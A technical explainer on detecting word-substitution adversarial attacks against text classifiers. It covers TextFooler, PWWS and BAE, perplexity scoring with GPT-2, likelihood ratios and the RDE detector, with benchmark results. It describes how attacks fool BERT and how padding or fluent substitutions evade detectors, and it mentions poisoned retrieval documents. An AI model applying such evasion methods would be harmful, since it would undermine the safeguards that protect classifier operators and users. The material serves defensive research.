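# Density-estimation detectors for adversarial text

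## What the detectors score and how they are tested

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model err without changing what the input means to a person. In text, changing one word can be enough. Density-estimation detectors defend against such inputs by using a model of normal text to estimate how probable a new text is, and flagging the text if the estimate is too low. Many of these detectors protect text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Others screen the prompts that people type into chatbots.

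An IMDB review calls a film "funny as hell, yet strange" and goes on to recommend it. A neural network that classifies reviews as positive or negative rated it positive with 96.72 percent confidence. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, then replaced "funny" with "laughable", and the network rated the review negative with 74.78 percent confidence. The substitution is imperfect because "laughable" usually describes a bad film, but anyone who reads the whole review would still see that it is positive.

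The operator of a classifier can try to make it label altered reviews correctly, for instance by adding such reviews with the right labels to its training data (adversarial training), or can simply detect altered reviews and discard them. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that discarding them is enough when the purpose is to learn what a population thinks, as when a company summarises thousands of customer reviews. An altered review comes from an attacker, not a customer, so including it would distort the summary even if it were labelled correctly. They also point out that adversarial training usually makes a classifier somewhat worse on normal inputs, whereas a good detector would let the operator handle normal and suspicious texts separately. Discarding is unsuitable when every input needs a reply, as in a complaints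 office that sorts letters by topic.

### Four word-substitution attacks

In 2022, Yoo and colleagues released a benchmark for testing detectors, a standard collection of texts altered by four attacks that swap whole words. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a newer detector, uses the same four attacks. It gives the usual reason for concentrating on words: spell-checkers often filter out attacks that misspell, and attacks that reconstruct whole sentences have low success rates and preserve meaning poorly.

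All four attacks work by trial and error against the victim classifier, the model under attack. The attacker sees only the victim's confidence scores. A program works out which words those scores depend on most, tries substitutes for them, and stops when the predicted label changes. The attacks differ in where the substitutes come from and how strictly the program checks that the meaning is unchanged.

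*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with substitutes drawn from a space of word vectors where synonyms lie close together. Each substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and a second neural network must rate the altered sentence as similar enough to the original. The best-known target is BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers adapt to classification. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9 to 13.6 percent while changing 6.1 percent of the words.

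PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is the attack that produced "laughable". It finds synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and may also swap a name for another of the same kind, such as one place for another. For each word, it picks the substitute that lowers the victim's confidence most. It orders the swaps by both the size of this drop and how far confidence falls when the original word is missing. People asked by Ren and colleagues to classify the altered IMDB reviews got 88 to 93 percent right, compared with 93 to 98 percent for the originals.

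*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose the substitutes. The attack hides a word and has BERT predict replacements, which suit the surrounding sentence but may change its meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad", so the attack keeps only candidates that leave the sentence similar to the original. Given the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". On one dataset, judges who rated naturalness from 1 to 5 gave the original sentences 4.26, BAE's 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17. BAE can also insert words, but Yoo and colleagues generated all four of the benchmark's attacks with TextAttack, a software library of attacks whose version of BAE only replaces words.

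TextFooler-adjusted is a response to criticism of the other attacks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a passage. The average rating was 3.28, on a scale where 3 was "not sure" and 4 was "agree". Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, but they had asked whether the two texts were similar, and people may well call two sentences similar when they differ by a few words and mean different things. Half of TextFooler's alterations also increased the number of errors found by a grammar checker. Morris and colleagues therefore kept TextFooler's search, added the grammar checker, and raised the required similarity until judges on average agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent.

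The benchmark shows the same fall. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB, AG-News (short news items classified by topic) and SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews). The similarity limits go up to 1, which means the texts or words are identical.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Similarity required: sentence / word | IMDB | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
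| TextFooler | Synonym vectors | 0.84 / 0.5 | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | BERT's proposals | 0.94 / none | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TextFooler-adjusted | Synonym vectors | 0.98 / 0.9 | 11% | 5% | 5% |

TextFooler-adjusted stays closest to the original wording, followed by BAE. TextFooler and PWWS are looser, and are the two that nearly always succeed on IMDB. Morris and colleagues traced most of TextFooler's success to its loose limit on word similarity. When they removed only the word-similarity requirement from their stricter attack, success on IMDB rose from 13.9 to 87.1 percent. High detection rates on TextFooler therefore call for caution, because a detector that catches it may be catching clumsy synonyms. An attacker can use fewer of these, but will then fail more often.

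How easily people notice the changes depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues asked judges to tell real sentences from altered ones in a mixed set. The judges were right 69.2 percent of the time for TextFooler and 58.8 percent for the adjusted version, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on language models that review academic papers. Its annotators, who were reading long articles, found TextFooler's synonyms harder to spot than small misspellings.

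The four attacks are old, but they seem to still be used partly because of the available tools. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which tests a defence against TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack, acknowledges newer methods but notes that TextAttack offers limited support for them.

### From novelty to a score

The idea behind density-estimation detectors predates these attacks. A trained network may become unreliable on data that differ from its training data. To give its owners some warning, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) proposed a measure of how novel each input is and demonstrated it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

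Novelty detection usually starts by fitting a probability model *p* to normal data. The detector then computes the density *p*(*x*), which measures how concentrated normal examples are around a new input *x*, and flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is below a threshold κ. Setting κ requires only normal data. For example, an operator who will tolerate false alarms on a tenth of normal texts can set κ so that a tenth of the texts in a held-out normal sample have densities below it.

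This is convenient because no one needs to collect attacks first. Some detectors instead learn from examples of altered text, which Yoo and colleagues consider restrictive because there are many kinds of attack and defenders rarely have real examples. The drawback is that the score measures how unusual a text is, and an unusual text need not be adversarial. A detector may therefore flag a sincere review full of slang or typing errors and miss an altered one written in plain, common words. The false-alarm rate will also change if people start to write differently from the sample used to set κ.

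Text offers two quite different things to model. The first is the sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the text:

*p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Perplexity, the usual score of this kind, is this product rescaled to account for the text's length. The calculation does not involve the victim classifier, so a text gets the same score whichever classifier it is meant to fool.

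The other candidate is the feature vector, the list of numbers (768 for BERT) that represents a text in the victim just before its final decision. The density model then describes where the vectors of normal texts lie. RDE (Robust Density Estimation), the detector that Yoo and colleagues released with their benchmark, works this way.

A one-letter change shows why the choice matters. Morris and colleagues changed BERT's classification of the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" by replacing "film" with "films". The sentence is still grammatical, and a language model would probably assign it a similar probability. But the feature vector must have crossed the decision boundary, because the classification depends only on that vector. It could in principle have landed among ordinary examples of the wrong class, in which case a density model of the features would not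 flag it.

### Error rates and test sets

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR.

Yoo and colleagues define TPR as the fraction of true adversarial samples among those the detector predicts to be adversarial, which is the definition of precision. Their reported numbers, however, are TPRs in the standard sense. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, they report a TPR of 96.6 percent and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) of 93.5 percent, with FPR at 10 percent and about as many adversarial texts as normal ones. If the detector flags 96.6 of every 100 adversarial texts and 10 of every 100 normal ones, precision is 96.6 / 106.6,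 or 90.6 percent, and F1 is 93.5 percent, as reported. The 96.6 percent cannot be the precision, because the detector would then have to flag about 284 of every 100 adversarial texts.

The third common measure, AUC (the area under the curve of TPR against FPR), needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those nobody would accept in practice. Two detectors in the benchmark have almost the same AUC against PWWS on SST-2, 0.866 and 0.867, yet at an FPR of 10 percent one catches 54.3 percent of the attacks and the other 79.9 percent.

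Besides IMDB, AG-News and SST-2, the benchmark includes restaurant reviews from Yelp. The median text has 161 words in IMDB, 152 in Yelp, 44 in AG-News and 16 in SST-2. Yoo and colleagues attacked four classifiers and ran their main detection experiments on two of them, BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Two classifiers, four datasets and four attacks make 32 combinations. The researchers dropped two because TextFooler-adjusted succeeded only about 80 times in 1,700 attempts on SST-2, too few for a test. They generated the altered texts in advance because 5,000 IMDB examples can take up to 44 hours.

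How one assembles a test set from these texts affects the results, and earlier papers had rarely discussed it. Yoo and colleagues describe two designs:

- In Scenario 1, the tester draws two separate groups of texts, attacks one group and keeps the successful alterations as the adversarial examples. The other group supplies the normal examples. The tester can choose the proportions, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for roughly half and half.
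- In Scenario 2, a single group supplies both, so that an altered text and its own original can appear in the same test. The proportions then follow from the attack's success rate.

Both scenarios fix the false positive rate at 10 percent. When TextFooler-adjusted attacks a BERT classifier on IMDB, Scenario 2 has about one adversarial text for every nine normal ones. RDE's true positive rate is 98.8 percent in both scenarios, but its F1 falls from 95.0 percent in Scenario 1 to 73.7 percent in Scenario 2, simply because there are more normal texts to raise false alarms.

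Both designs also leave out failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the argument for discarding adversarial text, because an altered review that keeps its correct label still does not come from a real customer. When they included failed attacks, detection dropped sharply for BAE and TextFooler-adjusted, the attacks that fail most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a failed attempt can be nearly identical to the normal text it started from.

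### When attacks are rare

Even one adversarial text in ten is probably far more than most systems receive. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial, and that the detector performs as RDE did on IMDB under TextFooler, with a TPR of 96.6 percent and an FPR of 10 percent. It flags about 97 of the 100 attacks and 9,990 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged inputs are adversarial.

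In general, if π is the share of inputs that are adversarial,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same detector has a precision of 90.6 percent when π is one half and just under 1 percent when π is one in a thousand. For half of the alarms to be true at the lower π, with the same TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.1 percent, a hundred times lower than the benchmark's. We can't tell how many attacks RDE would still catch at that stricter threshold from a TPR measured at 10 percent FPR. Yoo and colleagues say that the right FPR depends on the application, and that the field should move to a stricter standard as detectors improve.

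A company that only summarises reviews can tolerate losing a tenth of them, provided the false alarms fall evenly on positive and negative reviews. But a density detector removes unusual reviews, which may be disproportionately positive or negative. Suppose half of the 100,000 reviews are positive, and six in ten of the false alarms fall on positive ones. Discarding the flagged reviews would lower the positive share from 50 to about 48.9 percent. Without the detector, the 100 attacks could have shifted the share by at most 0.1 of a percentage point.

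## Scoring altered reviews with a language model

The simplest density detector needs only a pretrained language model. Yoo and colleagues included such a detector in their benchmark as a baseline, using GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a very short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/10 and 1/100, so that their product is 1/2,000. For a full review the product is too small to handle conveniently, so detectors take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is

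NLL = −ln *p*(*t*₁) − ln *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) − … − ln *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Natural logarithms give values in nats. The three tokens contribute 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61 nats, for a total of 7.60. A token to which the model assigned probability 1 would contribute nothing.

A text's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a sum of per-token terms that are never negative, so it grows with length. A 161-token review that averages 4 nats per token has an NLL of 644, while a 16-token sentence with the same average has an NLL of 64. To reach 644, each token in the sentence would need a probability of about three in a billion billion. A threshold on the sum therefore flags long reviews and passes nearly all short ones.

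This failure can be almost total. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained GPT-2 further on IMDB reviews and used the summed score to pick out SST-2 sentences as unfamiliar. The AUC was close to 0, so nearly every SST-2 sentence scored as more normal than nearly every IMDB review, because the SST-2 sentences were shorter. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found the same problem with much larger models, Llama-2 and Mistral. The AUC was 0.008 when long newsgroup posts were the familiar data and SST-2 sentences were the unfamiliar data.

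The usual repair is to divide by the number of tokens *n* and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(NLL / *n*)

The three-token text has a perplexity of 12.6, the cube root of 2,000. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is based on an average, it does not grow with the length of the text. When Arora and colleagues switched from the sum to perplexity, the AUC on the SST-2 sentences rose from near 0 to 0.969.

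### Dilution

Averaging also spreads the effect of an odd word over the whole text. If an attacker's substitution adds Δ nats to the NLL, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × exp(Δ / *n*)

Here Δ includes the surprisal of the substitute and any change in the surprisal of the tokens after it, which the model has to predict from a more unusual context.

If a text averages 4 nats per token, its perplexity is *e*⁴, or 54.6. A substitution that adds 6 nats to the total raises the average by 0.037 nats in a 161-token review, which brings the perplexity to about 56.7. In a 16-token sentence, the same substitution raises the average by 0.375 nats and the perplexity to about 79.4. These are the median lengths of IMDB reviews and SST-2 sentences, counting each word as one token. On this arithmetic, altered SST-2 sentences should be much easier to catch than altered IMDB reviews.

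### GPT-2 on the benchmark

The benchmark results do not support this. The table lists GPT-2's AUC for attacks on BERT, followed by its TPR at a 10 percent FPR.

| Dataset (median words) | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (161) | 0.769 / 48.7% | 0.717 / 37.8% | 0.673 / 27.0% | 0.679 / 24.5% |
| Yelp (152) | 0.766 / 40.2% | 0.742 / 36.2% | 0.652 / 16.3% | 0.631 / 16.3% |
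| AG-News (44) | 0.910 / 75.7% | 0.895 / 70.8% | 0.730 / 31.2% | 0.733 / 32.8% |
| SST-2 (16) | 0.731 / 31.7% | 0.734 / 29.2% | 0.670 / 22.2% | too few attacks |

Yoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity does better than chance but not well enough to serve as a detector. *RTD-Guard* reran the test in 2026, still using GPT-2, and got broadly similar results. On every dataset, perplexity does worse against BAE and TextFooler-adjusted, whose substitutes fit their sentences better, than against TextFooler and PWWS. On Yelp it catches 16.3 percent of BAE's alterations, while flagging texts at random would catch 10 percent.

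The shortest texts are slightly harder than IMDB reviews under TextFooler, and the mid-length news items are by far the easiest, so length does not have the expected effect.

One reason is that attackers change more words in longer texts. TextFooler changed 6.1 percent of the words on IMDB, or about ten in a median review. Ten substitutions of 6 nats each raise the per-token average of a 161-token review by 0.373 nats. One such substitution raises the average of a 16-token sentence by almost the same amount. A single word is 6 percent of that sentence, so the attacker cannot change a smaller share.

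Yoo and colleagues report how often each attack queried the classifier, but not how many words it changed. TextFooler made an average of 558 queries per IMDB review, 334 per AG-News item and 91 per SST-2 sentence. Dividing by the median lengths gives about 3.5, 7.6 and 5.7 queries per word. TextFooler probably had to work through more of each news item before the label changed, and it may have replaced a larger share of the words. Some of the difference must come from failed attacks, which also use up queries and are more common on AG-News.

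The scores of normal texts also vary more when the texts are short. If the surprise of single tokens has a standard deviation of *s* and the tokens are independent, the average over *n* tokens has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 3 nats, a value chosen for illustration, the average has a standard deviation of 0.75 nats for 16 tokens and 0.24 for 161. A rise of about 0.375 nats is half a standard deviation for the short text and 1.6 standard deviations for the long one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC would be about 0.64 for short texts and 0.87 for long ones.

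The observed gap between SST-2 (0.731) and IMDB (0.769) is much smaller, probably because the tokens of a text are not independent. A reviewer who writes in slang, or about an obscure film full of unusual names, raises the surprise of the whole review, and averaging over more tokens does not remove that effect. News items follow a more uniform style, which may be another reason GPT-2 does best on them.

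GPT-2 did poorly on IMDB against an attack that alters characters within words, even though the resulting misspellings hardly ever occur in print. Yoo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.550 with BERT as the victim and 0.640 with RoBERTa. On AG-News it was 0.713 with both. Dilution could account for much of this. Under the same illustrative assumptions, one 6-nat change in a 161-token review gives an AUC of 0.54. Genuine reviews also contain typing errors, so a misspelling is weak evidence of an attack.

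Arora and colleagues report an even worse result on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence implies the other. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on normal pairs and tested it on pairs with a spelling error in one word. The AUC was 0.439, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### When a low probability is the best evidence

A better language model might reduce some of this noise. It would still leave open whether a low probability is the right thing to look for. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, answers that question. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among normal texts and *q*(*x*) its probability among attack texts. Of all tests that keep the FPR within a given limit, the one with the highest TPR flags *x* when

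*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) > λ

where the limit determines λ. The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Flagging a text costs *p*(*x*) in false alarms and buys *q*(*x*) in detections, so the tester should start with the texts that give the most detections per false alarm.

A toy case shows how far this can differ from a threshold on *p* alone. Suppose that only three reviews are possible:

| Review | Share of normal inputs | Share of attacks |
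|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 50% |
| Slangy | 4% | 1% |
| Full of stilted synonyms | 6% | 49% |

The operator will accept a false positive rate of 6 percent. A density detector flags the slangy review first because it is the least probable. It then can't flag either of the other two without exceeding that rate, and it catches 1 percent of the attacks. The ratio test flags the stilted review and catches 49 percent.

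If *q* is the same for every text, a threshold on *p* alone is the best test, because the ratio is highest where *p* is lowest. For texts of a given length, *q* is constant when the attacker picks every token uniformly at random. Zhang and colleagues make this point about likelihood detectors in general. Random typing could in theory produce any text, but very little of what it produces is coherent language, so uniform randomness is a poor description of most unfamiliar text. It fits some of the gibberish that prompt filters are designed to catch much better than it fits an altered review.

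A word-substitution attacker starts from a normal text and changes a few words. If *a*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability that the attacker turns *x* into *x*′, then *q*(*x*′) is the sum of *p*(*x*) *a*(*x*′ | *x*) over all possible originals *x*, and the ratio becomes

*q*(*x*′) / *p*(*x*′) = Σₓ *a*(*x*′ | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*x*′)

The best test is therefore whether some nearby text, from which the attacker could have made this one, is much more probable, rather than whether this one is improbable compared with other people's reviews. An obscure film or an eccentric style lowers the probability of both the original and the altered version, so its effect largely cancels. Length also matters less. In the dilution example, the original is *e*⁶, or about 400, times as probable as the altered text whether it has 16 tokens or 161. But because the detector does not know the original, it has to consider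 every word that the attacker might have swapped, and a long text offers more chances for an innocent word to look suspicious.

Even this comparison fails when the substitution is fluent. If "movie" replaces "film", as in BAE's version of the sentence about delights and surprises, *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x*′) are probably almost equal. The ratio then depends almost entirely on *a*, which describes the attacker's habits. The most useful of these habits is that the attacker keeps only alterations that change the classifier's label. Language model probabilities computed without the classifier don't reflect this habit.

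The closest test of small, fluent edits by people uses IMDB reviews that annotators changed as little as possible to turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. These are not adversarial examples, because the edits change the meaning. Arora and colleagues scored the reviews by perplexity, using a GPT-2 that they had trained further on IMDB, and measured an AUC of 0.535, barely above chance. To catch 95 percent of the edited reviews, the detector would have had to flag 93 percent of the normal ones. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of the edited reviews reached 0.775, so the edits were detectable to some extent.

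### Unfamiliar data with high likelihood

The worst case so far has been attack text that looks about as probable as normal text, but attack text can also look more probable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this effect with images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension (a measure of surprise for each value in the image, where lower means more probable), and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower per picture. Two other families of density model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

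Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, note that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A biased coin shows how simple data can be highly probable yet abnormal. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But nearly all real sequences contain some tails, and 100 heads turns up less than once in 30,000 attempts. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this explains the image results. Normal data lie in a model's typical set, the region that holds most of the probability, which need not include the points of highest density. They propose testing whether the likelihood of new data is typical, so a likelihood can be suspicious for being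 too high.

Repetitive text, like the 100 heads, is unusual but highly probable under the model. Arora and colleagues tested a version of the MNLI pairs with "and true is true" repeated five times at the end of the first sentence. A person would notice this at once, but the AUC was 0.196, because each repetition is easier for a language model to predict than the last. For pairs built around antonyms, in which the second sentence repeats most of the first, the AUC was 0.045. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit repetition against such detectors. A second threshold for suspiciously low perplexity would catch crude padding but not fluent substitutions, whose scores lie in the middle of the normal range.

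### Likelihood ratios

If the best test divides by *p*, a detector needs a stand-in for *q*. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built one while trying to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. Their density model separated familiar from unfamiliar sequences poorly, with an AUC of 0.626. Its score depended mostly on the share of Gs and Cs in a sequence, which can be similar in different kinds of bacteria.

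They therefore trained a second model, the background model, on copies of the same data in which they had replaced some of the letters at random. The replacements destroy the finer patterns but leave much of the overall composition, so the background model learns little else. The new score is

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is the background model, and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. Whatever the two models score alike cancels out. This raised the AUC on bacteria to 0.755. In an image experiment in which plain likelihood preferred handwritten digits to the pictures of clothing it had learned from, the AUC went from 0.089 to 0.994. There the crude statistic was the amount of black background.

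For text, Zhang and colleagues use a general language model to stand in for *q*, and the same model after further training on normal data as *p*. A text is suspicious if the further training did not make it more probable. With Llama-2, this method raised the AUC for distinguishing newsgroup posts from SST-2 sentences from 0.008 to 1.000. For detecting spam in the Enron emails, the AUC rose from 0.721 to 0.991, although the further training used only legitimate messages.

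On text-message spam, however, the ratio lowered the AUC from 0.960 to 0.866. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to get past filters. A general language model assigns higher probability to coherent language, so it is a bad model of such messages. When they trained the stand-in on actual spam, the AUC rose to 1.000, as one would expect from the lemma. However, the detector then needed examples of the attack.

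A clumsy synonym in a film review may well cause the same trouble as those misspellings. The general model and the review model would both assign it a low probability, so subtracting one score from the other would remove much of the signal. A *q* that describes substitution, as in the sum over possible originals, would help, but a general language model does not supply one.

GPT-2 is old and small, and a stronger model would probably detect some awkward synonyms that it misses. But in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 to the 13-billion one changed the AUC of plain likelihood by less than 0.02 in every newsgroup and spam comparison. Attackers can also use language models. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2 to score fluent, machine-written documents that an attacker plants among the sources of a question-answering system,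 and the AUC ranged from 0.197 to 0.760. The lowest figure came from a collection of financial texts, where the planted documents had lower average perplexity than the genuine ones.

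## Robust Density Estimation on a classifier's features

Unlike perplexity, Robust Density Estimation (RDE) uses the victim classifier's feature vectors, which must change for the predicted label to change. Yoo and colleagues built RDE from standard statistical methods and fitted it only to normal texts.

The operator prepares RDE once for each classifier:

1. Run 8,000 of the classifier's training texts through it and record their feature vectors.
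2. Compress each vector from 768 numbers (for BERT) to 100 with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA).
3. For each class, estimate the mean and covariance of the compressed vectors with Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), a method that limits the influence of outliers.

Fitting takes about 25 seconds. To score a new text, RDE compresses its feature vector in the same way and computes the density under a Gaussian distribution for the class the classifier predicted. If an attack has made the classifier label a positive review as negative, RDE compares that review with genuine negative reviews.

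### The Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

A Gaussian in many dimensions has a mean μ, the centre of the cloud of vectors, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The density of a vector *z* with *P* numbers, under class *k*, is

*p*(*z* | *k*) = (2π)^(−*P*/2) × |Σₖ|^(−1/2) × exp(−*d*²/2)

*d*² = (*z* − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*z* − μₖ)

Here *d* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far *z* is from the mean in units of the spread in each direction. Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, uncorrelated axis. A point 0.5 from the mean along the wide axis has a *d*² of 0.25, while a point equally far along the narrow axis has a *d*² of 25. Among texts with the same predicted label, a smaller distance always means a higher density, so both give the same ranking. The determinant |Σₖ| matters only when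 comparing texts with different labels, because a tightly packed class has a higher density at the same distance.

Lee and colleagues (2018) used this distance with image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They chose a Gaussian because the last layer of a neural classifier computes class probabilities by a formula that also follows from Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. This makes Gaussian features plausible but does not prove it, since other distributions can lead to the same formula. In their experiments, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the classifier itself.

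Yoo and colleagues compare RDE with a simplified version of this detector, which fits the sample mean and covariance of each class to the uncompressed final features. The original also altered each picture slightly before scoring it, and combined the distances from several layers of the network using weights learned from validation examples. Yoo and colleagues left out the learned combination because they assume that no attack examples are available. The omitted parts can greatly improve detection. When Lee and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, the basic distance rejected 54.5 percent of the pictures of house numbers, and the full detector rejected 96.4 percent. RDE's advantage over the simplified version therefore doesn't show that it would beat the full 2018 method.

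### Two weaknesses of the plain fit

A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. In a two-class problem, 8,000 training texts leave about 4,000 per class to estimate them. Many features are also nearly redundant, so the data hardly vary in some directions. The matrix's eigenvalues are the variances along the data's principal directions, and Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest were around 10⁻¹², a standard deviation of one millionth.

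Computing *d*² involves dividing by these variances, so an error of 10⁻³ in the mean along a direction with variance 10⁻¹² adds (10⁻³)² / 10⁻¹², or 10⁶, to *d*². If the features were Gaussian and the fit were exact, the average *d*² of a normal text would be only 768.

This calculation shows how fragile the score is, but random sampling would hardly ever produce an error that large, because the sample mean is most accurate in the directions where the data vary least. With 4,000 texts and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, its typical error would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding errors in inverting the matrix are a more likely problem. So are new texts, which may differ slightly from the training texts in directions where the training texts barely vary.

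Outliers in the training data cause a separate problem. Texts whose feature vectors lie far from the rest of their class pull the mean towards them and inflate the covariance. The resulting Gaussian can then make the outliers look normal, which statisticians call masking. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, illustrate this with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none, whereas a robust version clearly flagged seven.

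### Kernel PCA and the robust covariance

Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and drops the others, including the nearly flat ones. Kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear transformation of the data. It never computes the transformed vectors and works instead from a similarity between each pair of original vectors. RDE uses the radial basis function

*k*(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−γ‖*z* − *z*′‖²)

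which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. For 8,000 texts this means a table of 64 million similarities, and memory is the reason Yoo and colleagues did not use more texts. Each of a new text's 100 coordinates is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training texts, apart from a constant. One side effect is that vectors very far from all the training data end up at nearly the same point, because their similarities are all close to 0. This probably matters little for altered reviews, which start from normal text.

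With 100 coordinates, the covariance matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries. The compression also makes MCD more practical. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five observations per dimension, which would be 3,840 texts per class for the full vectors but only 500 for the compressed ones. A sample of 8,000 AG-News texts provides about 2,000 for each of the four classes.

MCD looks for the *h* vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which amounts to finding the most compact group of that size. By default

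*h* = (*N* + *P* + 1) / 2

where *N* is the number of texts in the class. With 4,000 texts and 100 dimensions this is about 2,050, or 51 percent of the class. There are far too many possible groups to try them all. The usual algorithm starts from a small random group, computes its mean and covariance, selects the *h* vectors closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats. The determinant cannot rise from one step to the next, so the process settles. The program runs it from many starting groups and keeps the best result, though it may still miss the most compact group of all.

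Using about half of the data protects against the largest possible share of outliers, but it wastes information when there are few. Hubert and colleagues report that the resulting variance estimates are 20.5 percent efficient for ten-dimensional Gaussian data, so matching the precision of the ordinary estimate would take about five times as much data. A common remedy is to recompute the mean and covariance from every vector within a cutoff distance, chosen to include 97.5 percent of the data if it is Gaussian. This raises the efficiency to 82 percent. The compact half still determines where the core of the class is, but many of the remaining texts also contribute to the final estimate.

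The benefit of MCD has to come from a better centre, a better shape or a better balance between the classes. If MCD only scaled every distance by the same factor, the AUC would not change. A tighter Gaussian does not by itself make a detector stricter either, because the operator sets the threshold to give the desired false positive rate.

### Results on the benchmark

Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with GPT-2 perplexity, the plain Gaussian fit and FGWS, a detector based on word frequencies. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS's AUC was 0.001 higher. At a 10 percent FPR, FGWS caught more attacks than RDE in five combinations, all of which used PWWS.

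The ablations on IMDB with BERT show how much each step contributes. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at a 10 percent FPR.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 / 86.3% | 0.924 / 75.7% | 0.937 / 81.8% | 0.953 / 88.3% |
| With ordinary PCA | 0.952 / 89.5% | 0.931 / 77.9% | 0.942 / 83.5% | 0.962 / 92.8% |
| With kernel PCA | 0.968 / 96.3% | 0.946 / 86.9% | 0.958 / 92.5% | 0.976 / 98.2% |
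| RDE (kernel PCA and MCD) | 0.977 / 96.6% | 0.952 / 87.8% | 0.969 / 93.8% | 0.987 / 98.8% |

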